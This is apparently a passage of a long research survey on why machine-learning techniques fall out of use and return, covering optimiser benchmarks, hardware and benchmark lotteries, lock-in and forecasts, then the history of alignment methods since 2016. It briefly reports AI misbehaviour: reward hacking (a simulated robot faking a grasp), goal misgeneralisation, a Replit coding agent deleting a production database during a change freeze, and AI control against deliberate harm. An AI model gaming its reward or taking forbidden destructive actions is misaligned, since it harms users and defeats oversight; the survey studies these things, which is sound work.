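An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most language model developers have used AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately. Shampoo, from 2018, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. If G is the gradient for that matrix, its update is

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4),

where L adds up GGᵀ over the steps so far and R adds up GᵀG. Muon, from 2024, is simpler. It keeps a running average of the gradients, factors it as UΣVᵀ, and uses only UVᵀ. The matrix Σ holds the strength of the gradient in each of several independent directions. If two of these strengths are 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both.

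Shampoo and Muon are closely related. If Shampoo used only the current gradient UΣVᵀ, then L would be UΣ²Uᵀ and L^(−1/4) would be UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. The same step for R makes the whole update UΣ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ, which is Muon's rule without the averaging. Muon applies the same principle with fewer computational resources. Shampoo stores large extra matrices, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) notes that it needs significantly more memory than AdamW.

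*Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that Shampoo won one track of AlgoPerf, a contest that controls how much tuning each optimiser gets. But large developers adopted Muon. Moonshot AI used a variant for Kimi K2, and Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

In some early comparisons, Muon appeared twice as efficient as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that AdamW had been poorly tuned. They found that changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately. The best rivals, including Muon, were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the model trained with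 Muon did no better on standard tasks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW. From curves fitted to their results, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

That prediction depends on settings that Wen and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models. They checked the extrapolation for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but Muon's settings could still be wrong. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that such optimisers keep their lead if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow.

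Even careful benchmarks rank optimisers differently. According to Wen and colleagues, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) found that two improved versions of Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used 100,000 or fewer. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimisers that average the noise away.

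The result of a re-test also depends on what is held equal. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, in models from 1.3 to 15 billion weights. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. Using the same learning rate for both would also be unfair, because their best rates differ. Muon's best rate was about twice AdamW's in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, but about a third of AdamW's for fine-tuning a language model in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

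A lead in pretraining may not last through later training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that models pretrained with Muon forgot more during fine-tuning than models pretrained with AdamW. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models overtook the Muon models, and larger models reached this point with less data per weight.

The same pattern has already appeared in improvements to Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a variant that weakens weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights, as training goes on. With shared settings, the variant saved about a third of the computation. After Xin tuned both versions, about 90% of its advantage in loss disappeared, but the remaining advantage grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the models became eight times larger. These models were tiny, using at most 15 million weights per token,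 and the larger ones were trained with only one random seed. Settings extrapolated from the smaller models also raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte at the largest size, a sizeable fraction of the advantage Xin was measuring.

Muon therefore probably has a modest advantage in pretraining, but nobody has established whether that advantage grows or shrinks in the largest models. Developers have used Muon to train models with trillions of weights, so it works at that scale, but they did not train a second copy with a carefully tuned AdamW for comparison.

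### How researchers choose what to re-test

We can't use these studies to estimate what share of abandoned methods were wrongly abandoned, because researchers chose which methods to re-test after the fact. The LSTM and ResNet-50 were famous, had good public code and had already worked well for years. Hardly anyone runs 1,500 trials on an obscure recurrent design that seemed mediocre in 2015. A study in which an old method wins is also more surprising, and probably easier to publish, than one that confirms the method was worse. Both effects make the average abandoned method look better than it is.

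A re-test can also be wrong in the other direction, because it covers only the settings the researchers try. Researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent in batches of more than 128 examples, but they cite a 2025 study that found a very small gap between the two methods with the right settings.

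A successful re-test also doesn't show that researchers were wrong to move on at the time. The LSTM's score of 58.3 relied partly on using the same word vectors for input and output, an idea from 2016. Without it, the score worsened to 63.2. The longest training recipe for ResNet-50 took more than four days on four modern graphics processors, a large amount of computing for most groups in 2015. A later re-test doesn't measure what each method could do with the tools and budget available when researchers had to choose.

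To estimate how often the field drops a good method, someone would have to pick methods at random from a source such as one year's conference papers, fix the budgets and model sizes in advance, and publish every result. Xin registered some predictions beforehand, but only for one method that was already attracting attention.

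## General explanations and how they fit citation data, interviews and forecasts

Re-tests have shown that some neglected methods were nearly as good as the ones that replaced them, so quality alone cannot explain which techniques researchers drop. There are at least five general explanations: a change in what limits results, the hardware available, the choice of benchmarks, the growing supply of computing power, and the tendency of popular methods to improve because they are popular. Most episodes fit several of these explanations. The explanations differ more in what they imply about when an old technique should return.

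### Changed bottlenecks

The simplest explanation is that researchers use a technique as long as it helps with whatever is limiting results at the time. Layerwise pretraining fits this explanation well, since it helped image networks when labels were scarce but made almost no difference when labels were plentiful.

Machine translation is a longer example. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed a translation system that kept improving with more text, beyond a trillion words. The system relied on counts of short word sequences, and each doubling of the text gave the same gain in accuracy. Neural alternatives already existed. The encoder-decoder design dates from 1997 and came back in 2013. In 2006, Holger Schwenk and colleagues built a translator around Bengio's 2003 neural language model, but the idea gained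 little support until 2014. Google switched to neural translation in 2016.

Saphra and colleagues attribute the change mainly to hardware. Chip makers could no longer shrink transistors without using more power per unit of area, so they turned to processors that do many simple calculations at once, and these suited neural networks.

Some techniques in the same history did not come back. Translation researchers spent years building grammar and meaning into their systems, which often helped when they had little text. Google tested the promising methods at full scale, but its system was still a phrase-based lookup table when neural translation replaced it. Saphra and colleagues conclude that this work led to no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics.

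A bottleneck is easy to name after a technique returns, because some resource has nearly always changed by then. This explanation is more convincing when someone names the bottleneck in advance, as MiniMax did in 2025 when it predicted that longer texts would make efficient attention more important. However, the company partly fulfilled its own prediction by adopting sparse attention the next year.

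### Hardware and software

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Graphics processors, built for video games, happened to suit neural networks much better. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 system that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats. The following year, another system did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

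This goes further than the bottleneck explanation, because it implies that with different chips a different method would have succeeded. Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to test. Designing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so hardly anyone can build one just to test a neglected idea.

Hooker's main example of a possible loser is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced for images in 2017. It arranges units into small groups called capsules and strengthens the connections between capsules whose outputs agree. It was meant to handle rotated objects and part-whole relationships better than convolutional networks do. According to a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard that Hooker cites, capsule operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and other chips designed for large matrix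 multiplications. This put the idea at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware. A slow method can still be tested on small problems, and poor results there would count against the idea itself.

The hardware lottery explains part of the delay before AlexNet, though Hooker says little about the labelled photographs AlexNet also needed. This idea does not explain the decline of neural networks in the 1960s well, because the training method researchers lacked would have run on the computers of the time.

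Researchers can also change an idea to suit the hardware. In the 2020s, for example, they simplified recurrent layers to allow parallel training. Such adaptations may help explain why several old principles came back with new procedures.

Software can have a similar effect. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Several described choosing methods partly by how easy they were to implement. One recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers before shared libraries existed. Another said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Shared software makes the methods it supports easier to use, so other methods become relatively harder to try.

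### Benchmarks

A method also has to do well on the tests that reviewers expect to see. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models by their scores on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top few models.

The second figure is less dramatic than it looks. Six winners among 55 models is fairly few. Many of the models were transformer variants, and when scores are close, small differences can change the order. But a paper usually needs only one win to attract attention, so the choice of tasks could still decide which variant other researchers adopt.

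The results were similar on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that read long sequences. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues ranked separately. They also compared 32 image models on 19 tasks. The average rank correlation between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking was about 0.60, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

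Benchmarks can also favour a whole family of methods. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, because attention can relate each word in one text directly to each word in the other. They suggest that researchers might have developed convolutional language models further if the benchmark had used a different but equally reasonable set of tasks.

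However, a better method can win on a test that favours its rival. BLEU scores a translation higher when its phrases match a human translation, and researchers suspected as early as 2005 that this helped phrase-based systems. Google's neural translator still scored well above the phrase-based Moses on English to French. New benchmarks can also help a neglected principle return, as with Long Range Arena, which included the test with 16,000-step sequences that S4 solved. The benchmark lottery therefore seems to best explain choices between methods of similar quality.

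### Sutton's argument about computation

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computation outperform methods built on human knowledge of the task in the long run. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

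The argument depends on research projects being shorter than technological trends. If a fixed budget buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys less than three times as much after three years but about 1,000 times as much after 20. A researcher who needs results in three years benefits from building in human knowledge. Over 20 years, Sutton argues, that knowledge hinders progress, and search and learning do better because they can use the extra computation.

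The returns of neural networks and reinforcement learning fit Sutton's argument, as does the failure of grammar-based translation. But layerwise pretraining was abandoned even though it was also a general learning method and used plenty of computation. Sutton's argument can't be used to predict which of several general methods will win, which researchers often need to know.

It can also be unclear which side a method belongs on. Convolution builds in the human assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, yet Sutton counts convolutional networks among the winners. Large language models are even harder to classify, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton told Patel it was an "interesting question" whether they were a case of the bitter lesson. He expects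 systems that learn from their own experience to replace these models.

Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge had always turned out badly because researchers become attached to it. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had first imitated human experts, which is good evidence for Sutton's view, but Go is unusually well suited to self-play. The reinforcement learning that worked on mathematics and programming from 2024 onwards started with pretrained language models, which supports Patel's view so far.

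### Lock-in through early adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur shows that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit everyone to one that may not be the best.

Suppose method A is worth 10 to a user and method B is worth 12, and each gains 1 for every earlier adopter, because adopters fix bugs and share code. If the first user chooses on value alone, that user takes B, which raises its value to 13, and later users take B too. But if the first three users take A because it suits their hardware, A is worth 13 to the fourth user and B is still worth 12. The fourth user then takes A too, which raises its value to 14.

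After 100 users have chosen A, it is worth 110 to the next user. B would be worth 112 if all 100 had chosen it instead, but without adopters it is still worth only 12. The next 98 users to choose B would each get less than the 110 they could have had from A. The group has therefore ended up with the worse method, even though each user chose sensibly.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, models two kinds of users, one preferring method A and the other method B, who arrive in random order. Suppose each user gets 2 more from the preferred method, each earlier adopter of a method again adds 1 to its value, and each new user is equally likely to be of either kind. Users follow their own preference until one method is three adopters ahead, and from then on all of them choose that method. The lead reaches three after nine users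 on average, and either method is equally likely to win. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not their order of arrival could not predict the winner.

Arthur assumes that users choose once and keep their choice, but researchers choose again with every project, and a large company can pay to switch. Although the LSTM had years of accumulated code and tuning behind it in 2017, the transformer replaced it in most language research within a few years. Developers also gave up the popular ReLU for smoother activation functions with minor benefits. Lock-in is more plausible for whole designs than for their parts, because changing an activation function takes a few lines of code, whereas a new kind of layer may need new software, hardware support and a search for good settings.

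| Explanation | When an old technique should return | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed bottleneck | The resource it saves becomes scarce, or the one it needs becomes cheap | It returns although no resource has changed |
| Hardware lottery | New chips or software suit it | It wins although it runs badly on common chips |
| Benchmark lottery | Researchers adopt tests on which it does well | It ranks the same on very different tests |
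| Sutton's argument | It is a general method and computation becomes cheaper | Built-in human knowledge keeps winning as computation grows |
| Lock-in | Its advantage outweighs the work invested in its rival, or many users switch together | Slightly better methods quickly replace popular ones, even when switching is expensive |

### When to keep working on a losing programme

If hardware or chance can hold back a good idea, poor results are not always a reason to give it up. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if changes to it led to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only explained away its failures. He thought people could reasonably keep working on a degenerating programme, since some recover, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this advice never rules out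 continuing.

By Lakatos's standard, convolutional networks were progressive in the 1990s, at least in a narrow area, because they kept getting better at reading cheques. Bernard Widrow's attempts to train multilayer networks looked degenerating by 1966, because after years of work he had not found a general rule for training them, but other people later solved the problem. The standard is therefore of some use, but it would have led to the wrong forecast about multilayer networks, one of the most important cases.

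Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists have no fixed rule for when to change theories, so they judge the same evidence differently. He thought this was useful because some scientists then develop a new idea before the evidence for it is strong, while others defend the old one properly. It can be reasonable for a field to keep a few people on a losing programme even if it would be a mistake for most researchers to join it.

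### Papers that win recognition late

Citation records cover far more cases than any history could. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts many citations. Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). *SciSciNet*, a large collection of data on scientific papers, uses it too. Suppose a paper gets cₜ citations in year t and its best year is year T. Draw a straight line from its citations in year 0 to its citations in year T, and let ℓₜ be the height of the line in year t. The beauty coefficient is

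B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where the sum runs from year 0 to year T. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in its first five years follows the line exactly, so B is 0. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 falls below the line by 2, 4 and 6 in the middle years, so B is 12.

Ke and colleagues observed that existing citation models could not predict late recognition. They also found that the most extreme sleeping beauties became important outside the disciplines in which they first appeared. This fits the bottleneck explanation quite well, since another field may have a problem that the original field did not. Linnainmaa's work on rounding errors, which contained the method for training neural networks, followed this pattern.

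Papers that are neglected at first and highly cited later are rare. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield of 1.3 such papers in 10,000. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a paper's chance of an awakening falls rapidly with the length of its deep sleep, a period with almost no citations.

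Glänzel and Garfield's figure of about one in 8,000 is a share of all papers, most of which never introduced a technique, so it doesn't measure how often abandoned techniques return. Sleeping beauties also start out neglected, whereas layerwise pretraining was popular almost immediately. A technique that is famous, then abandoned, then famous again can have a low beauty coefficient. And when researchers rediscover an idea without knowing the earlier work, as seems to have happened with linear attention, the old paper gains no citations at first.

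### What language researchers say about their field

The researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed between November 2022 and May 2023 described a repeating cycle. After an important paper, many people apply the new method to one task after another, which one interviewee called "picking the low-hanging fruit". When the easy results run out, such papers become harder to publish, and researchers turn to the method's flaws and to alternatives. A technique can therefore go out of fashion because there is little left to publish about it, even if it still works.

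Several interviewees thought the field now concentrated too heavily on a single approach. One complained that when a technique shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned". Gururaja and colleagues checked this against the papers in the main archive of language research. In 2021, 46.7% of those papers cited the BERT paper. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year: the original transformer paper, with 27% in 2021, and GloVe, a method for making word vectors, with 21% in 2019.

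These figures support the idea that techniques attract more users because they are already popular, but researchers can cite BERT without using it. Any lock-in to BERT also lasted only a few years. By the time of the interviews, several researchers were already describing a shift towards prompting large language models, which means giving them written instructions instead of training them for each task.

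The interviewees disagreed about benchmarks. Some thought that the pressure for measurable progress, which grew after the US defence agency DARPA changed its funding practices around 2001, had stopped people from working on ideas that did not succeed immediately, including neural networks. Others said that benchmarks had helped the field drop elegant methods that did not work. The interviewees were recalling events from up to 20 years earlier, and they already knew which methods had later succeeded. They had all published at least three papers in the area, so the sample leaves out people who gave up early, perhaps because their preferred methods fell out of favour.

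Julian Michael and colleagues reached a broader group in 2022 with the NLP Community Metasurvey. They asked language researchers whether they agreed with 32 controversial statements and how popular they thought various beliefs were among their colleagues. Gururaja and colleagues found that their interviews agreed with the survey where the two overlapped. For example, many interviewees said that other people valued larger models, but few thought highly of making models larger as a research contribution. Arthur showed that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, so researchers may join a trend that few of them privately admire because they expect everyone else to join it.

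### The wager on the transformer

Most of these explanations came after the events they explain, so forecasts with a fixed date and a clear result are a better test. The best-known forecast of this kind is a bet between Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still be the state of the art on most benchmark tasks in language processing. Rush bet against it, encouraged by early results from S4.

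Within months, Rush said in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. They may therefore keep using the transformer even if it isn't the best possible design. Rush also described a loop in which chip makers design hardware for transformers because transformers work, which makes alternatives harder to explore. This combines the hardware lottery with lock-in. Rush called the bet as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

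Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle. In 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland wrote a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that is nearly the same as the wager. The combined estimate was 72% with 13 forecasters, rose to 90% with 16, and reached 98% with 19 by late 2025. The estimate on Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* was lower, at 64% at one point in 2026.

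Part of the doubt is probably about the wording. One trader on Manifold asked how to count hybrids. Another reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, still counts if the experts are transformers. Rush told Potts that the two of them would have to discuss some other cases.

In early December 2026 the wager has less than four weeks to run, and Frankle will probably win. Every model with recurrent layers that Raschka listed for that autumn also used attention. If such hybrids count as transformer-like, it is hard to see how Frankle could lose. If they don't, Rush still needs one to lead on most tasks. The closest candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on one index of general ability, and Anthropic has not published Claude's design.

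The Brier score can measure the accuracy of the forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A lower score is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if transformer-like models lead | Score if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early (72%) | 0.078 | 0.518 |
| Metaculus, late 2025 (98%) | 0.0004 | 0.960 |
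| Manifold, 2026 (64%) | 0.130 | 0.410 |

A good score on one question would not prove much about the forecasters, and still less about why the transformer lasted. Early estimates are more informative than late ones, because the leading design is easier to predict a few weeks ahead. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), for example, stood at 94% shortly before it closed in December 2025. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, which asked about the end of 2024, resolved as "no". Betting on no change would have worked there, but a bet in 2014 that recurrent translators would still lead five years later would have failed.

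The wager also doesn't measure the most interesting development, the return of recurrence alongside attention. Rush may lose even though most layers in some of the best open-weight models are now recurrent. The lock-in and hardware lottery explanations correctly suggested that attention would survive, but the bottleneck explanation better accounts for recurrence returning, because longer texts had made memory scarce.

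### Survivorship bias and techniques that have not returned

Backpropagation, reinforcement learning and recurrence have detailed histories partly because they came back. This survivorship bias can be very large. Suppose researchers abandoned 1,000 techniques and 30 returned, a rate of 3%. If historians wrote about all 30 but only one in 50 of the others, readers would know of 30 returns and about 19 failures, and might conclude that 61% of abandoned techniques come back.

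Deep belief networks, the stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines from 2006, have not returned to wide use. Classifiers no longer need them, and other methods generate images better. Capsule networks have not caught on either, and the grammar-based translators of the 2000s have no successors among the leading systems. The bottleneck explanation fits deep belief networks well, because the problem they solved has mostly gone away. For capsule networks, nobody knows whether the hardware or the idea held them back.

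Nobody has a sound estimate of what share of abandoned techniques return. No complete list of abandoned techniques exists, because researchers dropped many without saying so in a paper, and others failed before anyone published them. The answer also depends on whether one counts procedures or principles, since almost everything returns if it is described generally enough.

Recent techniques have also had less time to return. Capsule networks have had nine years, while rectified units took about four decades to become standard in deep learning. Counting every technique that has not yet returned as a failure underestimates how often techniques return, but leaving out recent ones discards most of the evidence, because the field has grown so much that most techniques are recent. A proper study would take a random sample of techniques in use in a particular year, define abandonment and return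 in advance, and follow them all for decades. It would also have to report how the rate of return changes with time since abandonment, because a technique out of use for two years may have very different prospects from one out of use for 30.

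## What happened to alignment techniques proposed since 2016

Survivorship bias affects accounts of alignment research too, because people mostly write about the methods that caught on. One remedy is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways an AI system could cause accidents and suggested methods for preventing each. Ten years later, all five problems remain unsolved, but researchers have dropped, renamed or absorbed many of the methods.

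### The five problems of 2016

The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Methods in use in 2026 | Methods now dormant or renamed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase to save time | Restricted permissions, requests for confirmation | Penalties for changing the environment (dormant) | The problem |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Combined rewards, isolated graders, tests that tempt a model to cheat | Hiding from the system how its reward works (dormant) | The problem and several principles |
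| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody was there to ask | Reward models trained on human judgements | Semi-supervised reinforcement learning (absorbed into RLHF) | The problem and the principle |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in a socket | Simulated and isolated environments | Risk-sensitive training (mainly in robotics) | The principle |
| Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | Detectors for unusual inputs | Reweighting the training data (rare for language models) | The problem, partly renamed |

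The most distinctive techniques aimed to prevent side effects. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but can't list every possible kind of damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) therefore discussed penalising any change to the environment. The simplest version measures how far the present state is from the starting state, but a robot trained this way would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

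*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this and other problems into small test environments. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but failed wherever that reward left out something the designers wanted. This was expected, because nothing in the algorithms dealt with such omissions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gave a fairly optimistic assessment of inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete and avoids some side effects.

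*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve. In its general form, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − β Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do on some other task i, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the short route past the vase earns 1.0 and the long route 0.9, but breaking the vase lowers the agent's prospects on another task from 0.8 to 0.2. With β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.3, so the short route is worth only 0.7 and the agent goes the long way. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) developed a similar idea.

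Three years later, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* listed impact measures in a "graveyard" of inactive research. Gavin Leech and collaborators published the review, the first of three annual indexes of the field, in November 2023. The entry refers readers to "power aversion", meaning training that discourages a model from gaining more power than it needs. The two ideas are related, since the formula above also penalises the agent for improving its prospects. But the review lists the state of research on power aversion as unknown.

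Language models probably removed the original bottleneck, which was having to define "change to the environment" mathematically. A model trained on most of the internet has already learned that people don't want their vases broken. It may still fail to act on what it has learned. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. Developers now mostly rely on ordinary engineering to prevent such accidents.

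Amodei and colleagues discussed penalising an agent's empowerment, a measure of how precisely its actions control its surroundings. They pointed out that this measure can understate an agent's impact. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) revives the idea in reverse, by training assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they help.

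Several of the ten suggestions about reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are now common practice, though often under other names. Developers combine several rewards, train reward models in advance and isolate the code that grades a model's work. The paper also proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and evaluators now build tests on the same principle. It also suggested rewarding an agent for the future its plan would lead to, before the agent could tamper with the reward. MONA, a 2025 method from Google DeepMind, is similar in that an overseer rewards each step according to how promising it looks.

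The term "scalable oversight" has survived, but its meaning has shifted. In 2016 it described the problem of training an agent when people could judge its work but didn't have time to do so often. The main proposal was for the agent to learn from rewards it saw in only a fraction of episodes, such as 10%. Researchers now use the term mostly for the harder problem of overseeing work that people could not judge reliably even with plenty of time.

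Safe exploration was probably the most studied of the five problems in 2016, according to Amodei and colleagues, but alignment researchers now give it much less attention. A language model learns by trial and error on text and in isolated computers, where most mistakes do no harm. One early proposal for safe exploration was to allow an agent only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. AI control, which Redwood Research made prominent in 2023, has a similar structure, in which a weaker but trusted model checks the work of a stronger one. The concern is now that the stronger model might cause harm on purpose, rather than through ignorance as in safe exploration.

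For distributional shift, the 2016 paper starts with reweighting the training data. If a speech recogniser's training recordings are 90% clean and 10% noisy, but half the recordings it processes in use are noisy, each noisy training recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clean one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This corrects the average error for the new mix, but 1,000 recordings now carry only about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contains no noisy recordings at all. Alignment researchers have since concentrated on a special case called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In a 2021 experiment, an agent was trained on video game levels where a coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

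The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are not a neutral sample. The paper selected problems that were ready for experiments, and some of its co-authors then spent years working on them, which helped keep them alive. It also left out interpretability, although Chris Olah, who became that field's best-known researcher, was a co-author.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

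RLHF grew out of the 2016 proposal to train a model that predicts the reward. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

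In reinforcement learning from human preferences, a reward model that scores one clip of behavior 2 points above another predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match people's choices. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, from about 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour. The method also led to reward hacking. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

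OpenAI applied the method to language models from 2019, first to control the style of a text and then to summarise posts and articles. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, made RLHF standard practice. The algorithms that maximise the reward have changed several times since then, for reasons that had little to do with alignment.

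Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which people write a short list of principles and a model does most of the judging. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and is trained on the rewrites. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices are used to train the reward model. In that first version, people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to recall the relevant part of a written policy and reason about it before answering. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes this as a repeat of constitutional AI.

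In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This partly reverses the reasoning that led researchers to learned rewards, which was that nobody could write down everything people care about in a form a computer could use. Writing it down became practical again once models could read English.

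RLHF was never abandoned. Its procedure changed, but its principle of learning from someone's judgements what to reward has lasted. Explicit written goals, by contrast, returned with a new procedure.

RLHF's popularity is weak evidence that it will align much more capable systems. The 2023 review guessed that roughly 1,000 people worked on RLHF and similar methods, against about 80 on reverse-engineering models. Companies adopted RLHF because it made their models more useful, and a method can do this even if it rewards answers that only look right. Commercial value can therefore keep an alignment technique in use whether or not it solves the problem it was developed for.

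### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each step a claim rests on ten others. A judge checking everything would have to follow ten billion lines of argument, but if each debater attacks the weakest claim at every step, the judge has to follow only one. In terms of complexity theory, a judge who can check only short proofs could in principle decide a much larger class of questions with perfect debaters.

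The language models of 2018 could not hold such an argument, so the experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels. It recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support their claims.

Results over the next few years were discouraging. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading arguments for two opposing answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. The 2023 review listed debate in its graveyard and gave the new names for it as "critiques" and "ERO" (externalised reasoning oversight).

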